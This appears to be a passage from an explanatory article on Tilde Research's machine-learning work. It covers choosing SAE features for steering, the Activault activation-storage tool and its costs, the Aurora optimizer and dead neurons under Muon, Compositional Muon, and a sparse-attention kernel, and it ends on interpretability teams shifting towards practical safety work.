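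Results on suppression are more relevant, and at least one is negative. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), who tried to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons by holding related SAE features at fixed values. This was less effective than existing methods. But removing a whole body of knowledge is harder than discouraging one coding habit, because the knowledge may appear in many forms.

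Choosing which feature to steer is also difficult. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and tested whether those with more understandable features were better at steering. To measure understandability, they had a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description which texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench scores. The rank correlation between understandability and steering was 0.298 (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement). Ignoring ties, someone who picked the more understandable of two SAEs would get the better one for steering about 65% of the time. For Gemma 2 2B alone, the correlation was 0.218 and could have been due to chance.

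Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the model's next word. Let p₁ to pₖ be the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. Their measure is

Cₖ = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + … + log pₖ)

They strengthened each feature and kept those that changed Cₖ the most. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.52% over the best earlier selection method. Among the features they kept, a feature's understandability was no longer related to how well it worked for steering.

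This weakens the commercial argument that a company can look up the feature for a complaint by name and switch it off. The name may be good enough for choosing a detector, but finding a feature that steers well requires trying several features and strengths and having a way to score the results. This was easy for Benchify's problem because a program can count regexes, and the same check made rejection sampling possible. On the tasks that Karvonen would prefer, where no such check exists, steering would have fewer competing methods, but choosing the right feature would also be harder.

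## Activault, Aurora and Tilde's move towards model training

Tilde Research's *Activault* is an open-source tool that stores a language model's activations for reuse. Training an SAE takes a very large number of them, and Tilde used a billion tokens for the Llama SAEs in Sieve. A team that discards the activations after each training run has to put the same text through the model again to try another setting.

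### Storing activations

Activault loads a model, attaches hooks to the layers the user picks, and feeds text through in batches. Each hook records the activations with the corresponding tokens, joins several batches into one large "megabatch" file, and keeps running statistics such as the mean. While the model processes the next text, Activault uploads finished files to object storage, a cheap kind of cloud storage such as Amazon's S3.

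One sample file from Llama 3.3 70B covers 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each, with 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the storage for one layer is

8,192 × 2 bytes = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB, per token

16,384 bytes × 1 billion tokens = about 16 TB

The sample file would take up about 1 GB, and a billion tokens would fill about 15,000 of them. A token's identifier fits in four bytes, and its activation takes up about 4,000 times as much space. Saving the activations from all 80 layers of the model for a billion tokens would take 1.3 petabytes.

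To train an SAE, the user streams the files back with a component called RCache. By default, it holds two files in memory and downloads the next ones while the SAE trains on the current one. According to Tilde Research, training should never have to wait for data after the first half-minute. The saved tokens help later with labeling the features, because they show the text on which each feature fired.

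Whether storage saves money depends on how often a team reuses the activations. Let C be the cost of computing them once, S the cost of storing them, R the cost of reading them back, and k the number of training runs. Then

cost of recomputing = kC

cost of storing = C + S + kR

By a rough estimate for a billion tokens and one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, storing activations becomes cheaper than recomputing them from the third run in a month, if reading them is free. The model does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 1.4 × 10²⁰ in total. A graphics processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need 97 hours, which costs $243 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. Storing the resulting 16.4 TB for a month would add $328 at an assumed $20 per terabyte.

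Tilde Research claims that Activault reduces the cost of managing activations by four to eight times, but doesn't say what it is comparing against. At the prices above, a team would need about ten runs in a month for storing activations to cost a quarter as much as recomputing them. That is realistic for a team comparing many SAEs, but a team that needs only one would lose money by storing activations. If the processors are used inefficiently, recomputing costs more, which favours storage. But reading stored activations isn't always free, and Tilde warns users to keep their processors and storage in the same data centre to avoid delays and transfer fees.

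Activault runs on Transformers, the library that Shlegeris had thought too slow for Sieve. The choice is easier to defend here because the model processes text without generating any. Tilde also tried faster software, but the job finished no sooner because the model produced data much faster than it could be uploaded. At 10,000 tokens per second, one hook on Llama 3.3 70B would produce 164 MB of data per second.

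Goodfire, which works with larger models, instead adapted SGLang, a fast program for serving models, to process tens of thousands of tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, collecting activations for 3 billion tokens would take about a year of processor time, according to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

### How Muon changes a model's weights

Tilde's publications from 2026 deal mainly with training. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) propose a new optimizer, or rule for updating weights. It modifies Muon, which developers have used to train large models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5.

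At each step, training computes a gradient, which gives the effect that a small change in each weight would have on the model's error. Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum. For a matrix of weights with m rows and n columns, the momentum M is also an m × n matrix, and it can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

This is the singular value decomposition. It splits M into separate patterns of change, whose strengths are the numbers on the diagonal of Σ. Muon discards the strengths and updates the weights by

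ΔW = −ηUVᵀ

where η is the learning rate. UVᵀ, known as the polar factor of M, has all the same patterns at strength 1, so a few dominant patterns can't crowd out the others.

Computing the decomposition exactly is slow, so Muon normally approximates UVᵀ by repeated matrix multiplication. Dewulf and colleagues trained a model with 340 million weights using three different approximations and the exact decomposition. The loss on held-out text was 2.607 with the roughest approximation, 2.584 and 2.583 with the two better ones, and 2.577 with the exact decomposition. They concluded that an improved optimizer should keep the polar factor as accurate as possible.

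### How neurons die

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. Its input matrices have one row per neuron, and each neuron's value depends only on its own rows. These matrices are tall, meaning they have more rows than columns. In the smaller of the two models in *Aurora*, the MLP has four times as many neurons as the activation has entries.

If recent gradients for one neuron have been small, its row in M is small too. Muon evens out the strengths of the patterns, but the row can remain small. Dewulf and colleagues prove a limit on its size:

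(length of row i in UVᵀ)² ≤ (length of row i in M)² / σ²

Here σ is the smallest strength in Σ. The left-hand side is the row's leverage, which measures its neuron's share of the update. A row of M whose length is one hundredth of σ has a leverage of at most 0.0001.

A neuron with a small update hardly changes, so it keeps contributing little to the output. The weights that carry its value out of the MLP then also tend to get small gradients and small updates. The gradient for the neuron's input weights passes back through those output weights, so small output weights keep the next input gradient small too. The neuron can get stuck in this loop. In the models Tilde trained with Muon, the neurons with the lowest leverage collapsed early and never recovered.

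To check whether this happens outside Tilde's experiments, Dewulf and colleagues examined two published models trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if its leverage was below 1% of the average in both input matrices and its typical activity was below 5% of the layer's median. In the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the 8,192 neurons were dead. Neurons were well used in the later layers, which divide their MLPs into many small experts with wide matrices, where the theory predicts no such problem.

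In the other model, Rnj-1, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons were dead, nearly all in the first ten layers. Almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so the type of text doesn't seem to explain their inactivity. They make up only about 1% of the total, so reviving them all might not improve the model much, whereas a dense layer like Laguna's could be wasting a substantial part of its capacity. The team calls these checks preliminary because it didn't have the training data and could examine the models only after training.

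### Aurora's two constraints

An obvious remedy is to rescale every row of the update to the same length, but this moves the update away from the polar factor. An earlier optimizer, NorMuon, takes roughly this approach, using a running record of row sizes.

For a tall m × n matrix, where m is greater than n, the columns of UVᵀ are orthonormal. Each column has length 1, so the squared entries of UVᵀ add up to n. If every row also had length 1, they would add up to m, so the rows can't all have length 1.

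Rows of equal length are still possible if each has a squared length of n/m, but rescaling the rows to that length generally spoils the columns. In a small example with invented numbers, an MLP has three neurons and each has two input weights:

| Neuron | Momentum | Muon | Muon with rescaled rows | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.82, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.82) | (0, 1) |
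| 3 | (0.03, 0) | (0.01, 0) | (0.82, 0) | (0.71, 0) |

Muon leaves the third neuron with an update 100 times smaller than the others. Rescaling the rows fixes that, but the columns now have lengths of 1.15 and 0.82 instead of 1. Aurora looks for an update that satisfies both conditions. For a gradient or momentum matrix G, and leaving out the learning rate, its goal is to

maximise Tr(GᵀU)

subject to UᵀU = I and (length of row i)² = n/m for every row

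Tr(GᵀU) is the sum of the entrywise products of G and U, so it measures how well the update U aligns with G. The condition UᵀU = I requires the columns of U to be orthonormal.

Dewulf and colleagues solve this approximately by alternating between the conditions. Aurora rescales the rows, computes the polar factor of the result, and repeats, usually two or three times in all. It finishes with the polar factor, so the columns are close to orthonormal but the rows may still differ a little. In the table, Aurora's rows can't be exactly equal because the momentum has no row pointing diagonally. The team proves that the alternation converges if it starts close enough to a suitable solution. They also built Riemannian-Aurora, a more exact but much slower version, for comparison. On momentum from a real training run, both versions met the two conditions very accurately within three iterations, though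 Riemannian-Aurora agreed better with the gradient.

### Does Aurora train better models?

Dewulf and colleagues trained models with 340 million and 1.1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each and tested them on eight benchmarks. The baselines were Muon, NorMuon and U-NorMuon, a simplified version of NorMuon that rescales rows only in tall matrices and needs no running record. These are the average scores and the scores on MMLU, in percent:

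| Optimizer | 340M, average | 340M, MMLU | 1.1B, average | 1.1B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 45.6 | 24.7 | 56.0 | 29.7 |
| NorMuon | 45.7 | 25.7 | 55.1 | 30.1 |
| U-NorMuon | 45.8 | 25.4 | 55.5 | 29.1 |
| Aurora | 46.4 | 24.0 | 57.2 | 38.8 |

Aurora has the best average at both sizes, but at 1.1 billion weights nearly all of its lead over Muon comes from MMLU. On the other seven benchmarks, Aurora averages 59.8 and Muon 59.7. A nine-point gain on MMLU would be impressive if it recurred in further runs. But MMLU offers four answers per question, and small models often score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the gain could come from learning to handle the multiple-choice format. At the smaller size, Aurora's lead doesn't come from MMLU, where it has the lowest score, but from the other seven benchmarks, where it leads Muon by about one point.

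U-NorMuon eliminated dead neurons in all of Tilde's settings, yet among the larger models it scored slightly below plain Muon on average. Preventing neuron death therefore can't by itself explain Aurora's higher score at this size. It may have helped only when combined with an accurate polar factor, as the team argues, or the differences may partly be due to chance.

Aurora adds little time to distributed training, because much of the extra arithmetic can run while the processors exchange gradients. On eight processors, it reduced tokens processed per second by 1% to 2.4%. On a single processor, which has no gradients to exchange, the reduction was 16% to 37%.

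Aurora also improved on NorMuon in the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a fixed loss in as few training steps as possible. It needed 25 fewer steps, less than 1% of the run. Combined with other researchers' methods, it reached the target in 3,175 steps, a record at the time. Aurora's advantage over Muon grew as Dewulf and colleagues made the MLPs wider. This fits their theory, since more rows share the same total update in a taller matrix. It also suggests that Aurora may be most valuable for model designs that developers currently avoid.

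### Work on attention

Tilde has applied similar reasoning to attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The layer computes how much one token draws on another from two matrices, W_Q and W_K, but the result depends only on their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ. Muon updates each matrix separately, so how much a change to W_Q affects attention depends on the current size of W_K.

Keigwin, Yang, Pai and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy in *Towards Compositional Steepest Descent*, and *Compositional Muon (CM)*, an entry in an online catalogue of optimizers, sets out the formulas. The update for W_Q is

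ΔW_Q = −(η/2) polar(m_Q C_K⁻¹) C_K⁻¹

where m_Q is the momentum for W_Q and C_K = (W_KᵀW_K)^½ measures the size of W_K in each direction. The update for W_K has the same form with the two matrices swapped.

If both matrices are single numbers, say W_Q = 10 and W_K = 0.1, their product is 1. With η = 0.01, Muon might raise each number by 0.01, which raises the product by about 0.1. Compositional Muon would raise W_Q by 0.05 and W_K by 0.0005. Each change adds 0.005 to the product, for a total of about 0.01, so the learning rate now controls how much the product changes, and the product is what matters to attention.

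Tilde has also written a kernel to reduce the computation that attention requires. Tilde Research's *NSA* implements Native Sparse Attention, a method DeepSeek designed. Each token attends to compressed summaries of the text, a selection of relevant blocks and a window of recent tokens. With the settings in Tilde's sample code, the selection covers 16 blocks of 16 tokens and the window covers 32 tokens, so besides the summaries, each token attends to at most 288 others, however long the text is.

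### Is this still applied interpretability?

Activault continues the work behind Sieve, since it is meant to make SAEs cheaper to train. The kernel is ordinary performance engineering. Aurora is harder to classify. Dewulf and colleagues, including Pai, describe it as a response to a fault that they "first observed empirically and then understood mechanistically", and they recommend designing other optimizers the same way. This approach resembles Pai's FACADE proposal, which would have searched for irregular structure inside a network without using labels and then repaired the weights.

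However, Aurora does not depend on what a neuron represents. A neuron counts as dead because its updates and activity are small, which is easier to check than whether an SAE feature's label is correct.

Aurora also bears on the objection that developers can improve models without understanding them. NorMuon already rescaled rows to even out the sizes of updates, and its designers did not have Tilde's account of how neurons die. Tilde's analysis added a reason to rescale only tall matrices and to protect the polar factor. In a comparison at 340 million weights, Muon's loss was 2.591, NorMuon's was 2.577 and U-NorMuon's was 2.561. Another variant with the same listed design choices as NorMuon had a loss of 2.564, so most of U-NorMuon's advantage over NorMuon may come from better tuning rather than from understanding the problem.

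Other interpretability groups have also changed course, though mostly towards different goals. Goodfire had retired its public SAE demo and API by February 2026, but it still builds tools for reading the activations of trained models. Google DeepMind's team pivoted to measurable safety tasks in 2025, and Anthropic's team has made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey explains that it has been difficult to fully account for a model's mechanisms and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

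These groups share Tilde's view that interpretability should be judged by how well it works on practical problems. But a monitor has to recover what a model is representing, which is the problem SAEs were meant to solve. Aurora avoids this problem by working on how the weights are learned, where a company can measure success by a lower loss or a better benchmark score. That is attractive for a small company because it no longer needs to find the right feature for each customer's complaint.
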